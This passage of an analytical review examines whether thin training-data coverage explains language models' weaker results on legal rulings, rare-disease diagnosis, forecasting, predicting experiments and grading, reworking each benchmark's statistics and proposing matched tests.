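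Documents don't help every model equally. Given the same statutes on the 2025 exam, GPT-4.1 scored 84% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54%, 10 points below Claude's closed-book score. In a matched comparison, a gap that remains after researchers supply the statutes may therefore reflect difficulty using documents.

For the written ruling, the models could use the elaborate system, while the human candidates had to rely on memory. The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 30, and Bielik, a much smaller model trained mainly on Polish text, 8. The pass mark was 50. GPT-4.1 got 18 of 20 points for constructing the document properly, 5 of 30 for analysing the facts, and 0 of 30 for its use of legal provisions. The other two also got zero for legal provisions. According to the examiners, GPT-4.1 had invented a problem that wasn't in the case and relied on irrelevant rulings, although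 its text looked professional at first sight. (GPT-4o, which graded the same ruling, gave it 88.)

So a model can answer most questions about a body of law and still fail badly at deciding a case under it. Bielik is an even clearer example. It answered 65.9% of the earlier questions closed-book, close to Claude's 69.5%, but when asked to decide the case, it wrote something that was barely a ruling. Its mostly Polish training may have helped it answer the questions nearly as well as Claude, while its small size may have hurt it on the longer task.

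The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from coverage. Each model wrote one ruling on one case, with no similar ruling under, say, American procurement law for comparison. The search system may also have missed the right provisions, which would account for part of the failure. Giving the models exactly the provisions needed for a good answer would show whether they could decide the case. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones might do considerably better.

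### Rare diseases and rare text

The word "rare" poses a similar problem in medicine, because a disease can affect few people and still have a large literature. One such disease is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which *RareBench* (2024) uses as an example to introduce its tests of rare-disease diagnosis. Rare diseases can also be hard to diagnose for reasons unrelated to how much has been written about them.

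Base rates are one reason a model can miss a rare disease even when its training data covers that disease well. Suppose disease A is 100 times as common as disease B, and a patient has a symptom that is ten times as likely with B as with A. The odds of B against A are 1/100 × 10, or 1 to 10. A model that knew everything about both diseases should still rank A first, so it would get every case wrong on a test made up only of patients with B who have this symptom.

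*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on hospital patients with rare diseases. A language model searched the records of 1,000 patients for mentions of rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results, leaving 145 patients with a total of 192 diagnoses. Each model received a list of a patient's symptoms and other findings and named the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, included the correct disease in its ten guesses for 40.1% of the diagnoses and ranked it first for 20.3%. The base-rate problem is smaller here because the models were asked only for rare diseases, though some rare diseases are still much rarer than others.

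Badhe and colleagues cite the study by Eiz AlDin and colleagues when they say that models do well on common conditions and badly on rare ones. But Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested no common conditions and didn't measure how much text exists about each disease. Their patients also had about 128 recorded findings each, over ten times as many as in some earlier tests, and a single finding can fit anything from one rare disease to more than 1,000. Models succeeded more often when a patient's findings overlapped with the textbook description of the disease, and tended to fail when the findings were ambiguous. This suggests that the models failed at least partly because the cases were difficult.

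Missing information, such as a blood test result, makes a disease harder to diagnose whether or not it is rare, and doesn't change how much text the model has seen about it. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models were better at reaching a diagnosis from comprehensive information than at listing the possibilities when information was lacking.

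Models also don't do well on every common condition. In the laboratory reports that Zhao and colleagues used, disorders of water, salt and acid balance had one of the lowest average scores (0.140), although doctors see them constantly and textbooks cover them at length. For acute pancreatitis, every model scored between 0.667 and 0.861. Each condition had few cases, but differences this large between familiar conditions make it risky to attribute a low score on a rare disease to its rarity.

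One useful check is to name the disease for the model. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) used a smaller specialised model to suggest rare diseases to a large language model, which then made its own list. With the suggestions, the large model was more likely to have the right disease among its top five. A name may be enough if the model already knew the disease and had only failed to think of it, but a model that knew nothing about the disease would also need a description. But the suggestions also carry information about the patient, so a better score doesn't prove that the model knew the disease well.

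A matched test would vary the two kinds of rarity separately. Researchers would count the documents about each disease in an open corpus, then pick diseases that affect similar numbers of people but differ greatly in how many documents cover them. For each disease, they would include typical and ambiguous patients. Physicians could help match the cases for difficulty, but they would need a description of each disease, because they also know less about diseases they rarely see. If models did worse on the diseases with fewer documents when patients were equally typical, and the gap closed when the models got the same descriptions, thin coverage would be the likely cause. Each group would need about 290 patients, twice as many as *MIMIC-RD* has in total.

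### Revising an opinion

Doctors have to weigh new information as well as name diseases. A script concordance test scores how such information shifts a clinician's opinion. For example, a woman suddenly becomes short of breath, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in her lung. The doctor then learns that she got off a long flight the day before. The test-taker rates whether this makes a clot much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2).

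There is no single correct answer, so a panel of experienced clinicians answers first. In the usual scoring method, the most popular answer earns one point, and every other answer earns a fraction proportional to the number of panel members who chose it. If six of ten clinicians choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points, and an answer of −1 earns none.

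Scores on these tests rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) tested 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Even specialists score well below 100, because they disagree with each other.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* collected 750 such questions from ten international datasets to test language models. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes this collection, lists specialties from emergency medicine to psychiatry and physiotherapy. According to *ER-Reason*, four leading models consistently performed below expert clinicians. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models often did worse than senior residents because they were overconfident. On this scale, overconfidence would tend to mean choosing +2 or −2 where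 most of the panel chose a milder rating.

Medicine is one of the best-covered professional fields, so a general shortage of medical text probably doesn't explain these scores. The models may have read too few accounts of how much a new fact changed a doctor's mind, which textbooks rarely record. Or their training may have made them overconfident in every field.

Other diagnostic tasks can give the opposite result. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. A model can therefore look better or worse than a doctor depending on the task, even within a single field and with no change in coverage.

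Script concordance questions could also test the effect of coverage directly. Researchers could write questions about diseases with a lot of training text and diseases with little, matching the two groups on how much the expert panel agreed. The model would answer each question with and without a one-page description of the disease. If the description closed the gap in scores between the groups, the model had mainly lacked knowledge. If its answers remained too extreme for both groups, the problem would be how it weighs new evidence, and adding more text about the less-covered diseases probably wouldn't fix it.

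## Forecasts and predictions of experiments across domains

Forecasting is a judgment task that eventually has a right answer, but the model can't have memorised that answer if it didn't exist when training ended. For example, a model can't have memorised the result of a later election the way it might have memorised an old bar exam.

Testing a model's forecasts on events after its training cutoff only works if the dates are right. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and treated outcomes from 30 June 2025 onward as unknown to the models. But the paper lists January 2026 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so at least 480 of the 1,152 supposedly unknown outcomes that model was tested on fell before its cutoff. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped much,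 since the older Sonnet 4.5 did about as well on the same questions.

### Base rates, luck and large numbers

Even when no answer could have leaked, a model can do better in one domain than another for reasons unrelated to coverage, such as a difference in base rates. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses 965 test questions about news events, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". A program that always answered "no" would be right 71.5% of the time. In a domain where only 10% of questions resolved "yes", the same program would be right 90% of the time.

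Brier scores have the same problem. Someone who gives the base rate p as the forecast for every question gets an average score of p(1 − p), which is 0.204 for a base rate of 28.5% and 0.09 for 10%. Li and colleagues use a standard formula that separates this effect from skill:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, and equals the score from always forecasting that rate. Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is the credit for giving different probabilities to groups of events that happen at different rates. For Claude Opus on the later questions, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193, only 0.022 better than always forecasting the base rate. A fair comparison of domains would use this improvement, calculated with each domain's own base rate.

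Some events are also hard for anyone to predict. There is plenty of text about football, since sports and fitness make up more of the web than crime and law. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast 104 matches with access to outside information and had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the bookmakers' odds. Giving each result a one-third chance would score 0.667. These scores add up the errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so they aren't comparable with scores for yes-or-no questions. If bookmakers do no better, more text about football probably wouldn't help the model much.

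The size of the number being predicted can also affect how well models forecast. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it only 61.5% to 79.1% of the time, even though the models could search a collection of news articles. For most models, the rate was over 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but under 65% when it was above 100,000. A field like public finance could therefore look thinly covered in the training data just because its answers run into the billions.

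### Four models and six categories

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared question categories directly. They collected about 10,000 questions from three forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025, and removed those that attracted little trading or tested nothing useful, such as "Daily coinflip". A language model sorted the remaining questions into six categories, and the researchers used 25 from each. Four models, all now superseded, received only each question and its posting date, and answered yes or no with a confidence level.

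GPT-5 got 84% right on geopolitics, 68% on technology, 64% on politics, 56% on finance, and 52% on both entertainment and sports.

These percentages are very uncertain. The 84% on geopolitics is 21 right answers out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 94%. The interval for finance is 37% to 73%, and for sports 34% to 70%. The 28-point difference between geopolitics and finance has an interval of roughly 3 to 49 points, and the true difference is probably smaller than 28 points because the two categories were chosen from opposite ends of the ranking. The other three models also scored at least 84% on geopolitics and at most 48% on finance, but they answered the same questions, so this mostly shows that these particular geopolitics questions were easier than these finance questions.

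Base rates could explain why. The paper doesn't report them by category, so 21 of the 25 geopolitics questions may have resolved "no", in which case a program that always answered "no" would have matched GPT-5. Forecasting sites often ask whether something dramatic will happen before a deadline, and usually it doesn't. A question about whether a stock index will close above a certain level may resolve "yes" much closer to half the time.

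Karkar and Chopra mention data coverage in their conclusion but didn't measure it. Their results are equally consistent with a coverage effect and with no effect.

### A Brier score that is too high

The study also reports Brier scores, and some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 has an accuracy of 88% on geopolitics and a Brier score of 0.40. Suppose it answers "yes" when it thinks "yes" is at least 50% likely, and "no" otherwise. Its probability is then within 0.5 of the outcome whenever it answers correctly, so a right answer adds at most 0.25 to the total. A wrong answer adds at most 1. The highest possible average is:

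0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The same problem appears in a second test, in which the models also received news articles. GPT-4.1's reported accuracy on geopolitics is 76% and its reported score is 0.46, but the highest possible score at that accuracy is 0.43.

The likely cause is that the scoring program treated a model's confidence in its answer as the probability of "yes". The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence level, but the paper's formula uses the probability of "yes". In one published response, a model estimated a 34% chance that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, and correctly answered "no" with a confidence of 0.66. The squared error should be 0.34², or 0.12. If the scoring program used 0.66 as the probability of "yes", it would have calculated 0.66², or 0.44.

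This explanation is an inference from the prompt, the formula and the published responses. The mistake may affect only some answers, since another response of "no" with a confidence of 0.65 was correctly stored as a 0.35 probability of "yes". GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have believable Brier scores on geopolitics (0.14 and 0.12).

*WorldReasoner* (2026) avoids the mix-up with a scoring rule for multiple-choice questions. If c is the confidence in the chosen answer, the score is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong.

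The accuracy figures don't use confidence, so this mistake wouldn't change them. But the Brier scores, and probably the calibration errors, aren't reliable evidence of which categories the models are well calibrated in.

### What added news did

For the second test, Karkar and Chopra gave the models up to ten news snippets per question, all published before the question was posted. Their search tool sometimes returned later articles despite the date limit, which they removed. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the snippets.

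| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with news | Average of four models | Average with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 84% | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 68% | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 64% | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 52% | 56% | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 56% | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 56% | 60% | 47% | 59% |

All four models improved in finance, and three got worse in entertainment. In technology, GPT-5 stayed the same and the other three got worse. The largest changes were seven questions out of 25, for GPT-4.1 in finance and DeepSeek-R1 in entertainment. Most changes were four questions or fewer.

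The improvement in finance suggests that the models had done worse partly because they lacked current information, such as recent prices. More pretraining text couldn't have supplied that information, because it didn't exist when the models were trained.

Adding news articles to a prompt can make a forecast worse. In one example, a model was asked whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, it took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month, and correctly answered "yes". The news search mostly returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same abbreviation, and with those in the prompt the model answered "no". Retrieval can therefore have the same weakness as training data, since a search may return the meaning that people write about most instead of the intended one.

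### Later results by category

Other studies find that models forecast politics better than finance or economics. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models summaries of relevant news along with each question. Eleven had better (lower) Brier scores on politics than on economics, with more than 80 questions in each category. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which studies ways of combining forecasts, the best single models scored between 0.075 and 0.111 across twelve groups of political comparisons. Across nine groups in finance, they scored between 0.210 and 0.247, close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give.

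Lu suggests that the form of the questions is one reason. A site may split a question about inflation into three, asking whether it will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. Lu notes that models may be worse at handling numbers. Splitting the question also changes the base rate, because only one of the three can resolve "yes".

Li and colleagues used a larger set of questions and gave the models no news. The table shows Brier scores for three of the models they tested on the later questions. It leaves out two categories with only 14 questions each and a large group of miscellaneous questions.

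| Category | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 |

Geopolitics was the best category for Opus 4.1 and the worst for Opus 4.6, on the same 34 questions. Opus 4.6's training data probably didn't contain much less text about geopolitics than Opus 4.1's, so coverage is an unlikely explanation. With so few questions, a few badly wrong forecasts could account for much of the change.

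Li and colleagues compare the models with one base rate for all the questions rather than one for each category, so the good weather scores may not reflect forecasting skill. If 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", someone who always forecast 15% would score 0.128, about the same as the three models.

The study doesn't measure coverage, but it divides questions into three groups by how much money people bet on them, and people probably write more about events that attract a lot of betting. All four Claude models did slightly better on the most heavily traded questions than on the least traded ones for events before the cutoff, but slightly worse, by 0.005 to 0.019, for events after it. This fits the idea that more text helps a model recall past events without helping it predict future ones. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and people may bet more on events whose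 outcomes are hard to predict.

No published study seems to relate forecasting accuracy to the measured amount of text on each subject. Football would be convenient for such a study because questions about famous and obscure leagues have the same form, and researchers could use bookmakers' odds to adjust for how predictable each match was. If models fell further behind the odds in leagues with less text, coverage would be a plausible reason. But bookmakers may also know less about obscure leagues, which would hide some of the effect.

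### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientists make forecasts whenever they decide which experiment is worth running. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, turned studies published after 31 March 2025 into 405 prediction tasks from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. In one, researchers gave food puzzles to two species of capuchin monkey and measured how well the animals tolerated each other while eating. The task was to predict which species would be more tolerant and better at solving the puzzles. (Brown capuchins were better at both.)

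The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the tasks right, while human experts got about 20%. None of the models could search the web. Some may have seen a few of the studies in training, since Li and colleagues estimate that the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, runs to July 2025. But having seen the studies would raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low.

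Sehwag and colleagues found chemistry the hardest field on average. The table shows accuracy for the experts and four of the models.

| | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 8.8% | 23.2% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| o3-mini | 19.3% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3% | 16.3% | 18.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.7% | 18.2% | 16.3% | 16.6% |

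Chemistry and physics have only about 100 tasks each, so the gap between them for GPT-5.2 amounts to three tasks. The experts' 17-point gap is too large to be chance. It may mean that the chemistry results were harder to predict, or that the experts were a poor match for the tasks. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people to tasks by specialism, but their list of specialisms for quantum and atomic physics includes zoology. They didn't count how much literature exists on each subfield, so we can't tell from the results whether models do worse where there is less of it.

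Another part of the study gives some evidence that missing knowledge wasn't the main problem. For each task, experts had listed relevant facts, mostly from earlier research. The models lacked less than 30% of these facts, and adding the full list to the prompt raised accuracy by only about 3 points on average. Most models did better with the full list than with only the facts they lacked. This resembles the experiment in which models could repeat new cancer findings but didn't apply them. However, the lists may have left out the facts that mattered most.

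The form of the question affected accuracy more than the field did. Without the list of facts, Gemini 3 Pro got 36% of multiple-choice tasks right, 22% of those that asked for a written answer, and 13% of those that asked for a number. The multiple-choice score is not far above guessing, since each task had three or four options. An earlier study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), used an easier format, in which models chose between a paper's real abstract and a version with altered results. The models did better than human experts. The two studies are consistent, because recognising a likely result is easier than producing one.

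When models predict experiments, the kind of text they were trained on may matter more than the amount. Journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models therefore overestimate how often experiments succeed. If so, this could happen even in a field with an enormous literature. The paper proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but reports no results.

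Models differed most clearly from experts in how well they judged which results they could predict. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on tasks they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy. Qwen3-235B's confidence averaged 4.7 out of 5, although it got only about one task in six right.

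But the models were more accurate on tasks the experts had rated as more feasible. An expert who doesn't know how an experiment will turn out may still be able to tell when a model's prediction is worth considering.

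## Grading and professional work across fields and languages

A grade can be checked only against another grade, unlike a forecast, which can eventually be checked against events. Grading is a judgment task whenever the grader has to weigh an answer's strengths against its faults. An exam answer about the eighty-four-year-old tenant might cite the right section of the civil code but overlook her dementia, and two examiners could reasonably give it different marks.

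Developers often use language models as graders because experts are slow and expensive. Many published scores, including the essay marks in the test of Taiwanese law, come from such graders. If a model grades badly in some field, researchers who rely on its scores will misjudge other models in that field.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who both pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

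kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose an expert and a model both mark 100 answers in each of two fields, and they disagree on 20 in each field.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 70 | 40 |
| Both fail the answer | 10 | 40 |
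| Only the expert passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the model passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |

In field A, each grader passes 80 answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The graders disagree equally often in both fields, but kappa is much lower in field A because most of the answers there are good. A low kappa in a thinly covered field could therefore be unrelated to coverage.

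A model's kappa with experts also needs to be compared with the kappa between experts, because experts disagree with each other. If two experts reach 0.5 on a set of answers, a model that reaches 0.5 with each of them agrees with them about as much as a third expert would.

### Rubrics that contain the judgment

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) compared grading by experts and models in finance and law. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions like those that they or their clients would ask. For each question, an expert wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 for a severe fault to +10 for an essential point. Two experts and three models then read answers to 101 of the questions and marked which criteria each answer met.

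| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on F1, so it seems to have graded about as consistently as they did.

But the rubrics left the graders little to judge. In a rubric for the hardship case, an expert might award eight points for noticing that the tenant knows nobody outside the building, and deduct five for discussing unpaid rent that nobody had mentioned. The expert has already decided that isolation matters and how much, so the grader only has to check whether the answer mentions it. A model with almost no knowledge of German law could probably do that. Good agreement on a rubric is therefore weak evidence that a model could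 grade without one. It is also weak evidence about coverage, since the rubric supplies the knowledge that thin coverage would leave out.

When models answered the questions in the same study, the best scores on the full set were 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law. These scores are consistent with the rubrics containing knowledge that the models lacked or failed to use. Overall marks also seem harder to get right than marks on single criteria, judging by GPT-4o's far too generous mark for the Polish procurement ruling.

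Coverage could still matter despite the near tie between finance and law, because different experts wrote the questions and rubrics in each field and nobody matched them for difficulty. There were large gaps on narrower topics, but they differed by model. On criteria about advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 only 0.16. Both developers could have collected much the same public text on tax, so the amount of text alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

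Researchers could test whether a model can supply the judgment itself by having it write the rubric. A second expert would also write one, without seeing the first expert's. If the model's rubric matched the original about as well as the second expert's did, the model would be able to identify what matters in the field. Repeating this in well-covered and thinly covered domains would test the effect of coverage much better than having the model check criteria that an expert has already chosen.

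### Less structure, less agreement

Agreement can vary widely within a single field such as medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used models as graders. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as checking clinical documentation, from 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured tasks, and from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The studies measured agreement in different ways, so these ranges give a rough ranking of the task types but not the precise differences between them.

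Clinicians also disagree with each other about complex reasoning. In the MedHELM study, agreement was 0.47 between a group of model graders and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. In HealthBench, agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. The models' low agreement on these tasks seems to reflect how hard the answers are for anyone to grade.

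Differences in task structure can look like effects of training-data coverage. Suppose a hospital finds that a model grader agrees with specialists at 0.90 in radiology and 0.55 in palliative care, and blames the smaller literature on palliative care. If the radiology task was to check that each report included the required items, and the palliative task was to assess a treatment plan, the difference in structure could account for the whole gap. The hospital should first measure how well two palliative specialists agree about the same plans. If they also reach only 0.55, training on more text about palliative care probably wouldn't raise the model's figure.

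A model grader may have the same gaps in training coverage as the model it is grading. Suppose a model writes that a German tenant of six years is entitled to three months' notice, and a grader from the same model family has learned the same wrong rule. The grader will pass the answer, although the right period is six months, and a second grader with the same gap will agree.

Shared ignorance among models is a reasonable worry in medicine, because 27 of the 49 studies used only GPT models as graders and 13 involved no human experts. Li and colleagues argue that standard agreement measures can't distinguish accurate grading from shared ignorance. This is true when models are compared with each other, but comparing them with experts can reveal shared ignorance if the experts know the right answer. The studies that involved experts used a median of only three, which may be too few to include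 someone who knows each rare condition.

### One grader in many languages

Comparing languages seems to offer a cleaner test of coverage, since researchers can translate an answer and leave its content the same. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five models and 25 languages, although no single task used all 25. They treated each language version of the same model as a separate grader and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two graders. They report an average of about 0.3. (The individual results in the paper average somewhat less, about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.)

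The figure of 0.3 measures how consistent a model is across languages, not how well it agrees with people, so it doesn't show that the graders were close to useless. It is also hard to interpret because every answer in the experiment was correct. A perfect grader would mark every answer correct, which makes the agreement expected by chance very high, as in field A above.

Two results show how misleading kappa can be here. The overall share of "correct" verdicts is enough to calculate how often two language versions of a model gave the same verdict.

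| | GPT-3.5, question answering | GPT-4o, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correctly accepted | 97.7% | 65.6% |
| Kappa across languages | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Same verdict in two randomly chosen languages | about 96% | about 79% |

GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, but its verdict changed with the language about five times as often as GPT-3.5's did on the other task. The experiment included no wrong answers, so it also can't show whether graders miss more mistakes in Telugu than in Spanish, which would matter more in practice.

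Fu and Liu also compared each model's verdicts in English with its verdicts in other languages. Agreement tended to be higher for European languages such as Spanish and German, and lower for languages with less text, such as Telugu. They suggest this is because models have seen more text in those European languages and because those languages are closer to English, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Aya-Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, was not noticeably more consistent than the others.

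More consistent grading across languages is also not necessarily more accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 across languages on one set of exam questions, where the grader was right only 56% of the time. On a set about how stories end, the grader was less consistent, with a kappa of 0.24, but was right 74% of the time.

Researchers need to compare model grades with human grades in each language to know how well the models grade, and they often don't. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model graders in multilingual settings or in languages with little text. Of these, 23 checked the grader against human or reference labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. One paper built a grader for conversations in five languages and checked it only on English ones. Eight papers made no such check,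 including one on Nepali, one on Yorùbá and one on 18 languages.

The review cites the 0.3 figure as evidence that reliability depends on the language, although it classes the experiment as a test of consistency. Two other studies it cites are more relevant because they include human judgments. In one, agreement between models and people dropped when the models scored single answers directly, particularly in Bengali and Odia. In the other, GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in languages with less text and those not written in the Latin alphabet. Both results fit a coverage effect, but the script and the way a model splits words into tokens could also contribute.

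### Three Wolof speakers and 450 scores

A study of Wolof, which about 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal, seems to suggest the opposite. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models score 450 answers written in Wolof, then asked three speakers whether they agreed with the scores. The speakers accepted 95% of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

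These percentages aren't comparable with kappa, because they have no correction for chance and the speakers were responding to scores the model had already given. Someone who would have given an answer 3 out of 5 might well accept a 4. Seeing the score first could also have changed what the speakers noticed in the answer.

Another part of the same study suggests that the effect could be large. Two native speakers rated 50 machine translations into Wolof on five-point scales. They gave the same rating for meaning in 64% of cases and for the quality of the Wolof in 68%. When a difference of one point counted as agreement, the figures rose to 88% and 100%. Rating translations is a different task, and the sample is small. Still, if two native speakers give the same rating only about two-thirds of the time, the 95% and 99% probably mean that the scores were close enough, not that the speakers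 would have chosen the same ones.

Splitting the speakers into two groups would settle much of this. One group would score each answer before seeing the model's score, and the other would see the model's score first, as in the original study. The first group's scores would give a proper kappa, and the difference between the groups would measure how much seeing the model's score influences speakers. Lecorvé and colleagues treat the model scores only as a way to compare systems.

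The study provides better evidence on the effect of adding text in a poorly covered language. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, which could barely use Wolof, and trained it on a mixture that included about 95 million tokens of text wholly or partly in Wolof, much of it machine-translated. On a scale where 0 represents random answering, the model's score for understanding Wolof rose from 0.07 to 0.33, and its score for writing it rose from −0.03 to 0.28.

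Twelve Wolof speakers also compared answers from five systems without being told which system had written them. The original Qwen model had an estimated 14% chance of winning a comparison, compared with 57% for the adapted model and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both Qwen versions started from the same base model, so the added training almost certainly caused the improvement. That training also included practice at tasks the tests covered, such as translation and summarising, so the gain reflects both more exposure to Wolof and more practice at the tasks. Most of those tasks required little weighing of evidence.

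### Professional work

*GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, covers professional work well beyond grading, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US economic output, then picked each sector's highest-earning occupations among those done mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and the tasks took an average of seven hours to complete.

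On a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the result describes models from 2025.

Results for any one occupation are much less certain because the subset has only five tasks for each, so one task won or lost changes an occupation's score by 20 points. Each task got nine comparisons per model (three attempts, each with three graders), but these aren't independent tests of skill in the occupation because they all involve the same task.

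A gap in a model's performance between two occupations could also come from the kinds of files workers produce. GPT-5 did better on plain text, and Claude did better on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its formatting carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points. If workers in one occupation mostly write memos and workers in another mostly make slides, a model could do worse at the second occupation no matter how much text about both it was trained on.

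A good score on *GDPval* is weak evidence about poorly documented work, partly because of how the test selected occupations. It included an occupation only if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, were digital. Computer work probably leaves more text behind than manual work, so this rule favours occupations that training data is likely to cover well. The test also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. It puts the full context in the prompt, whereas professionals often have to discover it.

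Disagreement among graders is another limit. Human experts agreed with each other about which piece of work was better 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, with neither figure corrected for chance. The experts therefore disagreed with each other almost as often as the grader disagreed with them. These overall figures don't show whether the grader is worse in some occupations than in others.

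### Questions for 116 occupations

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) covers manual as well as digital occupations. Its software collected documents from regulators, licensing bodies and professional societies and turned them into 480 multiple-choice questions with six options each. One question is how much anaesthetic gas a vet should allow in the air. The source gives a limit of 2 parts per million over no more than an hour, and the wrong answers include 1, 3 and 5. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered incorrectly.

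The questions test recall much more than judgment, and the models answered closed-book. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 62.4%, and GPT-5.4 got 60.3%. Scores for the leading models varied widely by occupational group:

| Occupational group | Accuracy of leading models |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 78–80% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 44–46% |
| Office and administrative support | 36–43% |

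GPT-5.4 also scored 0% for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens, but the test has only about four questions per occupation. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would miss all four about 2.5% of the time, so it would score 0% on about three of the 116 occupations by chance. The 11% score for flight attendants matches one right answer in nine attempts, perhaps because the test asked three questions three times each.

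The gap between healthcare and office work is probably real, since the groups average about 23 questions and healthcare has the most. But it isn't clear that coverage causes it. There is a lot of writing about office work, and a question about an obscure filing deadline can be hard in any field. Krishnan and colleagues also removed easy questions, which may have changed some groups more than others.

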